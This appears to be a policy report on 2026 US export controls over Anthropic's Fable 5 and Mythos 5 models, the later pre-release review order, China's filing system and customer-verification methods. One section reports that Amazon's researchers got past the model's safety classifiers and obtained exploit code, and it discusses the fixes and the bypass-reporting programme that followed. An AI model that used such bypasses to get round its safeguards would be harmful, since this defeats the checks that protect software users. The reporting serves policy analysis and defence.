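The letter quoted in Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) required Anthropic, until further notice, to apply for an "individually-validated license" before any export, re-export or in-country transfer of the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". The requirement included deemed exports, so it applied to Anthropic's foreign staff in the United States.

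Under this wording, either a user's location or their legal status could trigger the licence requirement. Anthropic would have needed a licence to serve a US citizen in Paris, because she was outside the United States, or a Canadian in Boston, if he counted as a foreign person. The only people clearly outside the requirement were those in the United States who were not foreign persons. Some press reports said that the order limited access to US citizens, and Anthropic's statement referred to "foreign nationals". Both descriptions overstate the restriction, because a US permanent resident is a foreign national but not a foreign person under the export regulations. This distinction makes screening harder, because a provider that sees a Canadian passport still has to find out whether its holder is a US permanent resident.

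Individual licences suit an exporter who knows each buyer. By Anthropic's description, it had deployed Fable 5 to "hundreds of millions of people".

News organisations that saw the letter described its reasoning differently. Bloomberg reported that Lutnick gave no basis for the restrictions. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reported that he cited a concern about military-intelligence users in China, Russia and other countries. The two descriptions are compatible because Lutnick named the kind of risk that the export regulations require but gave no facts to show that it existed. Anthropic had to infer from its conversations with officials that the bypass was the problem.

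### Why everyone lost access

Anthropic said that it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". Blocking foreign network addresses would have excluded most people abroad, but the order also covered foreigners inside the United States, who use American addresses and bank cards. Asking users to declare their status would have depended on honest answers, and Lutnick had threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for violations. A business customer might also share its account among Americans and foreigners, or pass the model's answers on to its own customers.

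The company also had a staffing problem because, according to Axios, many of its foreign-born employees need access to the models for their work. Even a service limited to verified Americans would have had to run without some of the people who built it.

Customers who bought Fable 5 through other companies also lost access. AWS offers the model through Amazon Bedrock, which keeps customers' data on Amazon's systems and lets them choose the region that holds it. Bedrock customers lost access despite these features because Anthropic asked AWS to revoke it "for all users in all regions". GitHub (2026) suspended Fable 5 throughout Copilot, its coding assistant, on the same day. Lutnick had written only to Anthropic, but the requirement applied whichever company sold the models. On Commerce's theory, a developer in Warsaw who used Fable 5 through AWS received an export, just as she would have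 from Anthropic. Cloud companies are also no better able to check nationality, since they know who pays the bill but often not who sends the queries. Older Claude models remained available on all these services.

Officials appear to have expected the shutdown. When Amodei telephoned Lutnick that night to say that the order would force the models offline, Lutnick replied that this was the goal, according to a US official cited in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026). Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* had already drawn the same conclusion from officials' earlier attempts to have the release paused. If the official's account is right, the worldwide shutdown was intended rather than an accident of bad drafting, and the order achieved it because Anthropic could not separate foreigners from Americans.

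### What alarmed the officials

Anthropic and the administration agree that Amazon's researchers got past a safeguard, but disagree about how much that mattered and how the company should have responded.

Anthropic first said, on 12 June, that a demonstration had found a few minor, previously known software weaknesses. In a fuller account on 30 June, it added that in one case the model had also written code showing how to exploit a weakness. The company then tested other models on the same material, and several less capable ones, including Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7, found the same weaknesses. All eight models tested on the exploit could reproduce it, including Anthropic's own small model, Haiku 4.5. Anthropic concluded that the bypass had given access to routine defensive work that its cautious classifiers would normally have blocked, but to none of the abilities that make Mythos 5 unusual.

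These tests come from an interested party, but they are specific enough for others to repeat. Katie Moussouris of Luta Security, an outside expert who read Amazon's report, also thought the government's reaction was disproportionate. By 14 June, more than 80 security specialists had signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's position. The tests show that what Amazon obtained was available elsewhere, but they do not rule out that a more persistent attacker would have obtained more.

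The officials' case rests largely on what the model can do without its safeguards. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits software weaknesses more effectively than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 is the same model, so a gap in its classifiers is more worrying than a similar gap in a weaker product. A White House official told Cai and Haslett that the administration had shown Amazon's findings to the National Security Agency (NSA) and felt it had "proof". David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, said that officials had asked Amodei to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and had reluctantly imposed the controls after he refused. An unnamed source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the government would never have imposed the controls if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access.

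Albergotti (2026), in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, cited one unnamed person who said that the White House acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. The person did not identify the group or explain how it gained access. Anthropic said that the White House had not raised Chinese access in their conversations about the bypass and the controls.

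Later reporting suggests a less dramatic account, in which officials were concerned about one of Anthropic's approved partners. According to Asia Business Daily's *U.S. Blocks Foreign Access to Mythos*, which cites the Washington Post, the administration had approved 111 organisations for access to Mythos. Anthropic then added about fifty more and took several days to name them, and officials began to consider export controls. The additions included a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of links to China. Wired identified the company as SK Telecom, which denies having ties to China, according to Tom's Hardware's *SK Telecom named as the Korean carrier at the center of Anthropic's*.

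SK Telecom employs seven people in China and earned about $1.9 million there in 2024. The concern was about its parent, SK Group, whose other companies have large Chinese interests. One of them, the chipmaker SK hynix, received access to Mythos in the same expansion, so a rule based on the parent company would have applied to SK hynix too. Anthropic revoked SK Telecom's access as soon as the White House asked, days before the June letter. The episode may have reduced officials' trust in Anthropic, but it does not explain why they still needed a worldwide order after Anthropic had complied.

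Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026). He said that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that tests AI models, does such assessments. Any testing of Amazon's finding must have been quick, because the letter came less than a day after Jassy's call.

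Some observers suspected a political motive. Earlier that year, the administration had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused contract terms that would have let the military use its models for all lawful purposes. Sacks denied any connection. Commerce has not published an explanation, so outsiders cannot rule out a political motive.

### How access returned

Anthropic's technical staff began meeting officials in Washington within days. According to the US official who spoke to Axios, the company wanted to show that it had already solved the problem, but CAISI and the NSA found its changes inadequate and asked for more. Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Both accounts can be true if officials wanted this particular gap closed regardless of how good the other defences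 were.

Lutnick sent a second letter on 26 June, two weeks after the order, not one week as Mayer Brown states. Under the terms quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Anthropic no longer needed a licence to supply Mythos 5 to organisations on an attached list, to their foreign employees or to its own foreign employees. The list contained more than 100 American companies and government agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time.

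The second letter did not mention Fable 5, so Mythos 5 came back first even though it had fewer safeguards. This was probably because Mythos 5 had a short list of known users, whereas anyone could open an account for Fable 5. Commerce had also stopped asking about the nationality of individual users at the listed organisations and relied on their employers instead. Oddly, the exemption let Anthropic's foreign engineers use Mythos 5 again, but they formally still needed a licence for Fable 5, which had more safeguards.

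Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June. His announcement, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026), ended the licence requirement for both models, though S&P Global calls this a partial reversal.

| Dates in 2026 | Licence needed for Fable 5 | Licence needed for Mythos 5 | Customers with access |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9–12 June | No | No | General public (Fable 5); selected partners (Mythos 5) |
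| 12–26 June | For any foreign destination or foreign person | For any foreign destination or foreign person | None |
| 26–30 June | For any foreign destination or foreign person | As before, except for listed organisations and foreign staff | Listed US organisations (Mythos 5), as Anthropic reconnected them |
| From 1 July | No | No | General public (Fable 5); approved US organisations (Mythos 5), with wider access under discussion |

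Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own services worldwide on 1 July. Classmethod's *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) confirmed that it was available on Amazon Bedrock the same day. Mythos 5 came back more slowly. Anthropic was still coordinating with the government on access for other American and foreign partners, even though it no longer needed a licence to supply them.

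The withdrawal came with conditions. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) lists three commitments that Lutnick cited in his letter: Anthropic would look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick wrote that Commerce could reimpose the controls if the company broke its commitments or circumstances changed. The commitments therefore gave the government a say over models that Anthropic had not yet released, as well as the two in dispute.

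Anthropic made several changes of its own:

- **Safeguards.** A new classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time. Fable 5 tells the user when this happens and passes the request to the older Opus 4.8. The classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding.
- **Government testing.** Anthropic promised officials earlier access to models that advance abilities relevant to national security, and to the safeguards around them. It also promised staff and computing power for joint research.
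- **Reports of new bypasses.** The company opened a programme for outside researchers to submit bypasses and began setting up a team to watch for reports around the clock.
- **Nationality data.** Anthropic changed its privacy policy during the shutdown to say that it may collect information on citizenship and nationality. HSF Kramer presumes that it did so to comply with the order.

The 99 per cent figure covers a single technique. Anthropic says it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to such bypasses, so officials can expect more of them. The privacy policy change allows the company to collect nationality data, but does not show that it can verify the data. Fable 5 returned without any nationality condition, so the data would matter mainly if Commerce brought that condition back.

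### Problems with licensing and problems with the letter

Any licence requirement based on nationality would have caused some of this trouble. With a year's notice, Anthropic could have built a document-checking system, but it would still have had to ask a huge number of people for their immigration status and exclude those who refused. American customers would have had problems too. A company in Chicago with one Canadian developer would have had to stop that developer from using a tool the rest of the team used.

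An export licence is also poorly suited to the danger that officials described, because anyone who knows how to bypass a safeguard can do so, regardless of nationality. If Anthropic had been able to exclude only foreigners, an American criminal could have kept using a model whose safeguards officials considered faulty, while security teams in allied countries would have lost access. Export controls determine who receives an item, but a faulty safeguard calls for a power to order a repair or a temporary withdrawal for all users. Commerce achieved such a withdrawal only because Anthropic could not exclude foreigners alone.

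The licence requirement was sudden because Commerce imposed it by a letter that took effect immediately. Companies had about four months to prepare for most of the duties in the AI Diffusion Rule. Even a few days' notice would have let Anthropic keep serving customers whose identity it already knew. Commerce could also have exempted trusted American organisations from the start, as it did two weeks later, so that they kept a tool they were using to find weaknesses in their own systems.

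The government also failed to publish criteria for the controls. An administration official told Axios that other companies' models did not pose the same threat because they were less capable than Mythos, which implies a test based on capability. Yet Commerce lifted the controls after Anthropic improved its safeguards, although the underlying model was as capable as before. Other developers could not tell whether strong capabilities or weak safeguards would lead to controls on their own models. Hoefer, who criticised the absence of a published standard, points out that CAISI already evaluates frontier models before release under agreements with the major developers, so the government has the means to assess them.

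Anthropic has proposed part of such a standard, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. They would score each bypass on four points: how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily others can find it. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's finding would score low on the first. Developers would benefit from a lenient scale, so a government would need to set its own thresholds. But a shared scale would have given Amodei and the officials something more definite to argue about on 12 June.

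Commerce also imposed the worldwide licence requirement with less review than a routine licence application receives. The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary applications, but Kessler told the House committee that no interagency review had taken place for this decision and that an is-informed letter did not require one.

Acting quickly by letter would have mattered more if Amazon had found a way to unlock all of Mythos 5's capabilities. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, provided a law sets out a transparent and fair process. An emergency order can meet that standard if officials publish the criteria beforehand and give their reasons soon afterwards. Secrecy may also make future emergencies harder to detect. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that the order could discourage developers from being open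 with the government about their models.

Kessler saw the deterrent effect differently. When Representative Ami Bera asked whether the government could get the next developer to come forward voluntarily, Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

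## Can a government decide who gets a new model without a licensing law?

On 2 June 2026, ten days before Commerce wrote to Anthropic, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a gentler procedure. The order invites AI developers to show the government their strongest models before release and to choose the first users together with officials. It gives nobody the power to refuse a release, but before the end of June OpenAI had withheld a finished model from the public because officials asked it to.

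### What the order provides

BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a lobbying firm's analysis, describes the order as a scaled-back version of an earlier draft. Trump was due to sign that draft on 21 May but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after David Sacks raised concerns. The final text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days, until 1 August, to set up the following procedure:

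1. Security agencies develop classified tests of how capable AI models are at cyber operations.
2. The director of the NSA, after consulting other officials, decides what result makes a model a "covered frontier model".
3. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is still developing falls into this category.
4. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners".
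5. The developer and the government together select the trusted partners that will get the model early.

The 30 days end when the model is released to trusted partners, though some summaries treat them as a wait before public release. The text doesn't limit how long the partners may have the model before everyone else, and it sets no deadline for officials to finish their tests. A developer that follows every step could therefore wait much longer than a month to release the model to the public.

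The early release is meant to help defenders. The order also tells agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain security tools, including covered models where appropriate. If these organisations and the companies that write their software get a model first, they can repair weaknesses before attackers can use the same model to find them. The benefit depends on choosing partners who can make the repairs.

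Only hacking ability makes a model "covered". A model that was good at designing pathogens but poor at finding software flaws would fall outside the procedure. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the order does not define the term.

Testing for ability avoids a weakness of thresholds based on computing power, such as the 10<sup>26</sup> operations in the AI Diffusion Rule. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, explains that developers can stay below such a threshold by structuring their training differently, and that cheap additional training can change what a model can do without exceeding it. But before training starts, a developer can't know how its model will score on a secret test, though it does know how much computing it plans to use.

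The order also changed which agencies lead the testing. Since 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI had let CAISI test their models before release, according to the James Madison Institute, a think tank. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* notes that the order divides responsibility among national security agencies and does not give CAISI the central role.

Section 3(c), the order's best-known promise, provides that nothing in section 3 authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This clause only limits how officials may read section 3. Section 5 preserves agencies' powers under other laws, including Commerce's power over exports. The June controls on Anthropic therefore do not legally contradict the promise, although the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a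 De Facto Licensing System* describes a "stark contradiction" between the two. A developer could follow the voluntary procedure in full and still receive a licence requirement.

### The staged release of GPT-5.6

Officials began influencing releases before the framework existed. On 25 June, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology, had asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. It was the first time the US government had asked an American developer to restrict a model before launch.

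OpenAI released the model the next day to about 20 companies. GPT-5.6 came in three versions, and the limit applied to all of them, including Luna, the cheapest. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) said that even Sol, the strongest version, did not reach the "critical" level of hacking ability on the company's internal scale. Sol had found flaws in the Chromium and Firefox browsers but had not, on its own, turned them into a complete working attack.

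Accounts differ on who chose the companies. OpenAI wrote that it had "shared" their participation with the government, which could mean only that it gave officials a list. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the government had approved them. *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns* (McNeal, 2026), citing The Information, reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff the government would be "approving access customer by customer". Altman had little reason to exaggerate the government's role to his own employees. If his description is right, officials could veto individual customers, which goes further than the joint selection described in the order.

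OpenAI complied but objected in public. Altman announced the limited preview as "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. OpenAI added in a statement that this kind of process should not become the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from users, cyber defenders and partners abroad. The company called its cooperation a short-term step towards wider availability and a repeatable process for later models.

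On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI a "green light" for a broad launch, and the public got GPT-5.6 the next day. *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 after US government approval* (Stan, 2026) describes it as the first American frontier model to pass through a government access process. The public had waited 13 days, not much shorter than the Anthropic outage, but the delay did less damage because nobody lost a tool they were already using.

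At the same time, the government was choosing Anthropic's users through Commerce's list of organisations that could resume using Mythos 5. Commerce relied on its licence requirement for that list, whereas OpenAI's list followed from a request. Officials did not publish the admission criteria for either list. De Mooy calls the approved list "industrial policy without accountability" and considers it potentially the most consequential part of the process.

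### An unpublished framework

The administration finished the framework on time but did not release it. On 3 August, a White House official confirmed that it was final and that companies would discuss it at the White House the next day, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the White House would not say what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. It was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders did not know about it, and it appears not to have been published since.

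*White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported the day after the industry meeting that the plan would exempt open models. The AI Diffusion Rule had a similar exemption, but the rationale for exempting open models is weaker when nobody can download the model yet, because a review before release is the only chance to influence an open-weight model.

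The exemption is defensible on practical grounds. A Chinese developer such as Moonshot AI would be very unlikely to submit its next model to the NSA, so a review of open models would mostly delay American ones. The exemption also adds little risk while the best open models remain weaker than the best closed ones. The case for it would be much weaker if an American developer planned to publish the weights of a model as capable as Mythos 5.

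### The autumn releases

OpenAI released its next major model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September. *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Brockman, OpenAI's president, said the US government had asked for no changes. Selected organisations received the model first, and paying ChatGPT users were to follow within days.

OpenAI rated Astra as more dangerous than GPT-5.6. It was the first model the company placed at its "critical" level, meaning it may be able to find and exploit unknown weaknesses in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI itself slowed the release to add safety testing. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch version refuses advanced tasks such as writing a demonstration attack for a known weakness.

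The short gap between Astra's two launches doesn't show that officials had become more relaxed. They may have finished testing the model before the announcement, as the order intends, or the stronger safeguards may have satisfied them.

Later that month, OpenAI pulled the release of GPT-6.1 after security worries (Hale, 2026, *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries*). Delays like this are hard for outsiders to interpret because a company may be acting on its own test results or on a quiet request. The order doesn't require anyone to disclose the reason or publish a list of reviewed models. Anthropic, Google and Meta announced updates to their leading models in the week of Astra's launch, but the public can learn whether officials reviewed them only if a company or an official chooses to say so.

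Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. As with the June models, they are one model with different safeguards. Anthropic offers Fable to all users and invites organisations working on cybersecurity or biomedical research to apply to it for Mythos (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). In June, by contrast, Commerce decided who could use Mythos 5.

### Is this licensing in all but name?

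A licensing law forbids people to do something without permission and punishes those who do it anyway. The order does neither. Just Security, a law and policy journal, argues that the order could not lawfully have done so, because it invokes no statute and courts would quickly stop a permit scheme without one. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* reads section 3(c) as a rejection of an "FDA for AI", a body that would approve models as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines, but adds that a mandatory system would need the classified benchmark.

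Critics on both the right and the left answer that developers take part because they fear what happens if they refuse. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) calls the order "a de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime" and cites the treatment of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 as confirmation. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, describes the June export controls as an implicit threat to every later frontier model.

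The timing supports the critics. When the White House approached OpenAI, Fable 5 was still offline after Anthropic had refused to withdraw it voluntarily. Officials have not disowned the threat, and Kessler came close to repeating it in a remark to Congress about BIS's tools. The June letter's weak legal basis gives developers little protection, because a court victory a year later would come too late to save a launch.

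Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI described its cooperation as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's situation. OpenAI had other reasons to cooperate, including a chance to shape the framework while officials were still writing it. It has also delayed models on its own initiative. But it had planned to open GPT-5.6 to everyone and changed that plan only because officials asked.

The comparison with licensing is fair for GPT-5.6, because officials influenced the launch date and, by Altman's account, decided on individual customers. The evidence from the autumn is weaker, because Brockman's description of the Astra review fits equally well with a genuine consultation or with OpenAI needing permission and receiving it.

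The informal system also gives developers less protection than many licensing laws would. Licence applicants can usually read the criteria, and often have a right to written reasons and an appeal. Under Section 5, the order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government. A developer that disagrees with the NSA's finding has no procedure for challenging it.

### The case for a quick process

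Officials have good reasons to want a flexible system. Congress can take years to pass a law, while a new model can make a test obsolete within months. The Congressional Research Service expects early access to help agencies find a model's weaknesses and ways it could be abused before it is public. BGR considers the voluntary framework a workable start but expects some disagreement over the 30 days. De Mooy, a critic of the framework, accepts that reviewing such models before release is reasonable in principle.

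But officials can act quickly without having unlimited discretion. De Mooy proposes a maximum review period after which the developer may release the model by default. Officials who wanted a longer restriction would have to name their legal authority and give reasons. They would also have to choose from a fixed set of outcomes, such as release, release with conditions or a limited delay. None of these rules would stop the NSA from updating its tests every month.

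A voluntary system can also miss models. The Congressional Research Service warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part, if the criteria are too narrow or if the review is too short. Fear of export controls may push reluctant developers to take part, but their participation would then be less voluntary.

The Center for American Progress accepts that a president may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model. It wants Congress to grant that power temporarily, with mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. Such a law would make intervention easier to defend in court, and so probably more common, but developers would know its limits.

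### Secrecy, large firms and allies

Secrecy is the most common complaint about the framework. The Center for American Progress gives two hypothetical examples: a president could favour a company he had invested in, or give one political party early access to a model before an election. It worries that nobody outside the government would notice.

Officials can reasonably reply that publishing the tests would show hostile states which attacks worry the NSA and let developers train their models to pass. That justifies keeping the tests secret, but not the rest of the framework. De Mooy notes that the government long published the encryption key lengths that triggered export controls while keeping its assessment methods classified. Officials could similarly publish the kinds of ability that trigger a review, the time limits and the criteria for trusted partners. But according to De Mooy, days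 after Trump signed the order, the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models.

The secrecy may also favour large firms. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that the companies that have read the rules are large and that open-source developers were largely absent from the preview. A coalition of groups from the left and the right wants the text published. A growing company needs to know where the threshold lies before it spends money on a model that might cross it, even if, as a defender of the framework could say, few small firms train models powerful enough to be covered and the exemption spares open-source developers.

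A company on the list of trusted partners can use a new model for weeks before its competitors, and De Mooy expects that smaller firms, researchers and civil society groups will never have the standing to negotiate a place. A short preview limited to security work would do little to disadvantage those left off the list. The GPT-5.6 preview was broader, since partners could also use the models for general programming.

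Allied governments don't know whether they may examine a model before its release. Conner asks whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The order contains no such ban. It doesn't mention foreign governments, and its confidentiality requirements apply to the access that developers give the US government. A ban in the unpublished framework would be a real loss, because British officials tested Fable 5's safeguards before its launch. The European Union would have little power to demand access before release, since the European Commission's powers to evaluate a model begin only once it is on the market, as Constantin notes in the article on Astra.

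The United States might argue for keeping the circle of testers small because each additional tester increases the risk of a leak. That argument would justify security agreements with close allies more easily than excluding them.

### China's published system

China openly requires some AI providers to go through a regulator before launch, a requirement the American order disclaims. Its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, in force since August 2023, cover services offered to the public in mainland China. Providers whose services can influence public opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and file details of their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. In practice, a provider files through the regulator's local office and waits for acceptance before launching to the public.

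A technical standard from February 2024 sets out how providers should assess themselves. Providers need a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk, from political subversion to discrimination and breaches of privacy. At least 90 per cent of a sample of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 per cent of the questions it ought to refuse, and no more than 5 per cent of those it ought to answer. The regulator publishes the names of registered services, which numbered 346 by the end of March 2025.

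| | American framework | Chinese filing system |
|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Executive order that invokes no statute | Published regulation |
| Participation | Voluntary on paper | Compulsory for public services that can influence opinion |
| Main concern | Hacking ability | Political and other harmful content |
| Criteria | Classified tests, unpublished framework | Published, with numerical pass marks |
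| Public record | None required | List of registered services |

A Chinese developer can therefore prepare for its assessment in a way that an American one cannot. But the Chinese system is still illiberal, because its published criteria include censorship and the regulator has wide discretion over when to accept a filing. Some American critics fear a similar result at home. The James Madison Institute warns that officials with power over releases could ask a developer why its model disagrees with federal policy. A published American rule would at least make such a demand visible, and a developer could challenge it under the First Amendment.

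The Chinese filing system controls what people in China may use. The regulation expressly excludes services that a company does not offer to the public in mainland China, so it does not control who may use Chinese models abroad. Beijing can limit foreigners' access through a separate catalogue of technologies that companies may not export without a licence. In August 2020 it added several AI technologies to the catalogue, including speech recognition and personalised recommendation, which gave it a say over any sale of TikTok's algorithm.

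China could extend the catalogue to frontier models, but it would have to decide, as Commerce did in June, whether remote use counts as an export. It would also have to act before a model's weights are published, because a new restriction could cover Kimi K3's successors but not the copies of K3's weights that foreigners already hold.

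## How can a provider find out who its users are?

A restriction on access works only if the provider can tell permitted users from barred ones. Anthropic could not do this in June 2026. Online services usually know little about their customers. Respondents to a Commerce Department consultation said cloud companies have no standard set of questions for new customers but normally require an email address and a means of payment, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). In a know-your-customer (KYC) check, a company must verify who a customer is, who owns it and sometimes what it intends to do. Banks have had to carry out these checks for decades.

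### Location, nationality, employer, owner and purpose

Location is the easiest fact to check. Every request comes from an internet protocol (IP) address, and commercial databases match most addresses to a country. The provider can compare the result with the customer's billing address and phone number. But a virtual private network relays traffic through a server elsewhere, so a user in Shanghai can appear to be in Tokyo. Honest users can also appear to be in the wrong place, for example if a Polish company routes its staff's traffic through an office in Texas. An IP check mainly stops people who don't try to evade it, though investigators may find the logs useful later.

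A provider needs a document to verify a user's nationality, and many identity documents don't show it. A driving licence usually proves identity but not citizenship. A passport proves one nationality, but its holder may have another. Rules also define US and foreign persons differently. Commerce's January 2024 proposal for cloud companies counted anyone located in the United States as a US person. A Canadian living in Boston on a work visa would have been a US person under that proposal, but was a foreign person under the June 2026 order.

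A provider can check where a user works by asking for a work email address, but this shows only that the user controls a mailbox at the company. A contract with the company is better evidence, especially if the provider checks the company against an official register. The company can then vouch for its staff, but the provider relies on the company to close the accounts of people who leave.

Ownership is difficult to establish partly because each rule defines it differently. The 2024 proposal covered individuals who exercise substantial control over a customer or own at least 25 per cent of it. A company with five equal shareholders would have had no owner to name unless one of them also exercised substantial control. Anthropic excludes companies that are more than 50 per cent owned by firms from certain countries. The November 2026 chip rule depends on where a customer or its ultimate parent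 company has its headquarters. Under the 2024 proposal, a provider would have had to identify a man in Shenzhen who personally owned 30 per cent of a Singaporean company, but his stake would not trigger Anthropic's rule.

A provider can ask for shareholder lists and check them against company registers. However, BIS has warned of "opaque ownership structures and limited access to accurate ownership data" in some jurisdictions, as Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Warns Industry About Added Compliance Obligations for New 50% Rule* (2025) reports. The warning accompanied the September 2025 rule on affiliates of restricted companies, which BIS later stayed until 9 November 2026 (Federal Register, 2025). BIS treated a large minority stake or a shared board member as a red flag that exporters had to investigate.

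The consequences of a mistake depend on the standard of liability. The affiliates rule held exporters strictly liable, so an honest error about ownership was no defence. Under the November 2026 rule, a chip supplier needs a licence only if it has "knowledge" of the prohibited use, as Morrison Foerster explains. In export law, knowledge includes awareness that something is highly probable, and officials can infer it when a company deliberately avoids learning the facts.

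Purpose is the hardest of the five facts to verify. A customer can say what it plans to do, but the provider may be unable to check. Some cloud companies offer "confidential computing", which makes it impossible for them to see a customer's data. They can still see how many chips a customer uses and how heavily it uses them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites classifiers that recognised AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten model designs. Nobody has systematically tested these classifiers against customers who disguise their work, and even a correct result would not show what the model is for.

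The provider of a hosted AI service can read its users' queries but may not be able to tell an attacker from a defender, since both may ask the same question about a software flaw. The attackers Anthropic detected in September 2025 had claimed to be doing defensive testing. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, suggest combining several weak signals. A provider might inspect a customer's logs if a classifier flagged dangerous content and the customer's computing use jumped at the same time, unless the customer was verified and the activity fitted its known business. A KYC check would help the provider interpret behaviour as well as decide whom to admit.

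### Resellers, cloud platforms and shared accounts

Many users never deal with the developer directly. The evidence about them then lies with another company, which may not have collected it.

| Route to the model | What the developer can usually see | Who is best placed to check the user |
|---|---|---|
| Direct account | Email address, payment, IP address, queries | The developer |
| Reseller | The reseller's account | The reseller |
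| Cloud platform | Little beyond what the platform passes on | The platform for the company, the company for its staff |
| Employer's shared account | The company and its combined queries | The employer |
| Another firm's app | The app maker's account | The app maker |

A company may not know all the ways its staff access a model. After the June 2026 order, Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised businesses to look for internal tools, sales platforms, customer workflows and code-management systems that sent requests to the two models. These tools typically use one credential for all their users, so the model's developer sees one customer when there may be hundreds of people of many nationalities.

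A provider can have its resellers and business customers check who their users are, either under a contract or because a rule requires it. This works well for employers, who know their staff and have already seen their identity documents. It works less well for resellers, who earn money from each sale and may be in countries where American investigators can't compel them to hand over records. The US Commerce Department cited this difficulty as one reason for its 2024 proposal.

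### Three designs for companies that rent out computing

Governments and researchers have developed know-your-customer (KYC) rules mostly for rented computing, or infrastructure as a service (IaaS). Three designs differ in how many customers they cover and who does the checks.

| | Egan and Heim's scheme, 2023 | Commerce's IaaS proposal, January 2024 | BIS chip rule, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
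| Customers covered | Anyone renting enough computing to train a frontier model | All foreign account holders | Remote users of H200-class chips exported to China or Macau |
| Who checks | The computing provider | The American provider and its resellers | The Chinese buyer, which reports through the exporter |
| Ownership test | Individuals with control or at least 25 per cent | Individuals with control or at least 25 per cent | Headquarters of the ultimate parent |
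| Purpose | Stated by the customer, compared with usage | Reported only for training of large models | No military, intelligence or weapons use |
| Status | Academic proposal | Apparently never adopted | In force |

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes detailed checks on very few customers. The provider would use its billing records to set warnings at, say, 50 and 80 per cent of a computing threshold, and would cut off any customer who reached the threshold without passing the check. To pass, a company would describe its project and supply proof of incorporation, the names of its directors, and the nationality, home address and identity number of each beneficial owner. The provider would report high-risk customers to the government, such as those with unclear funding or strong ties to a country of concern.

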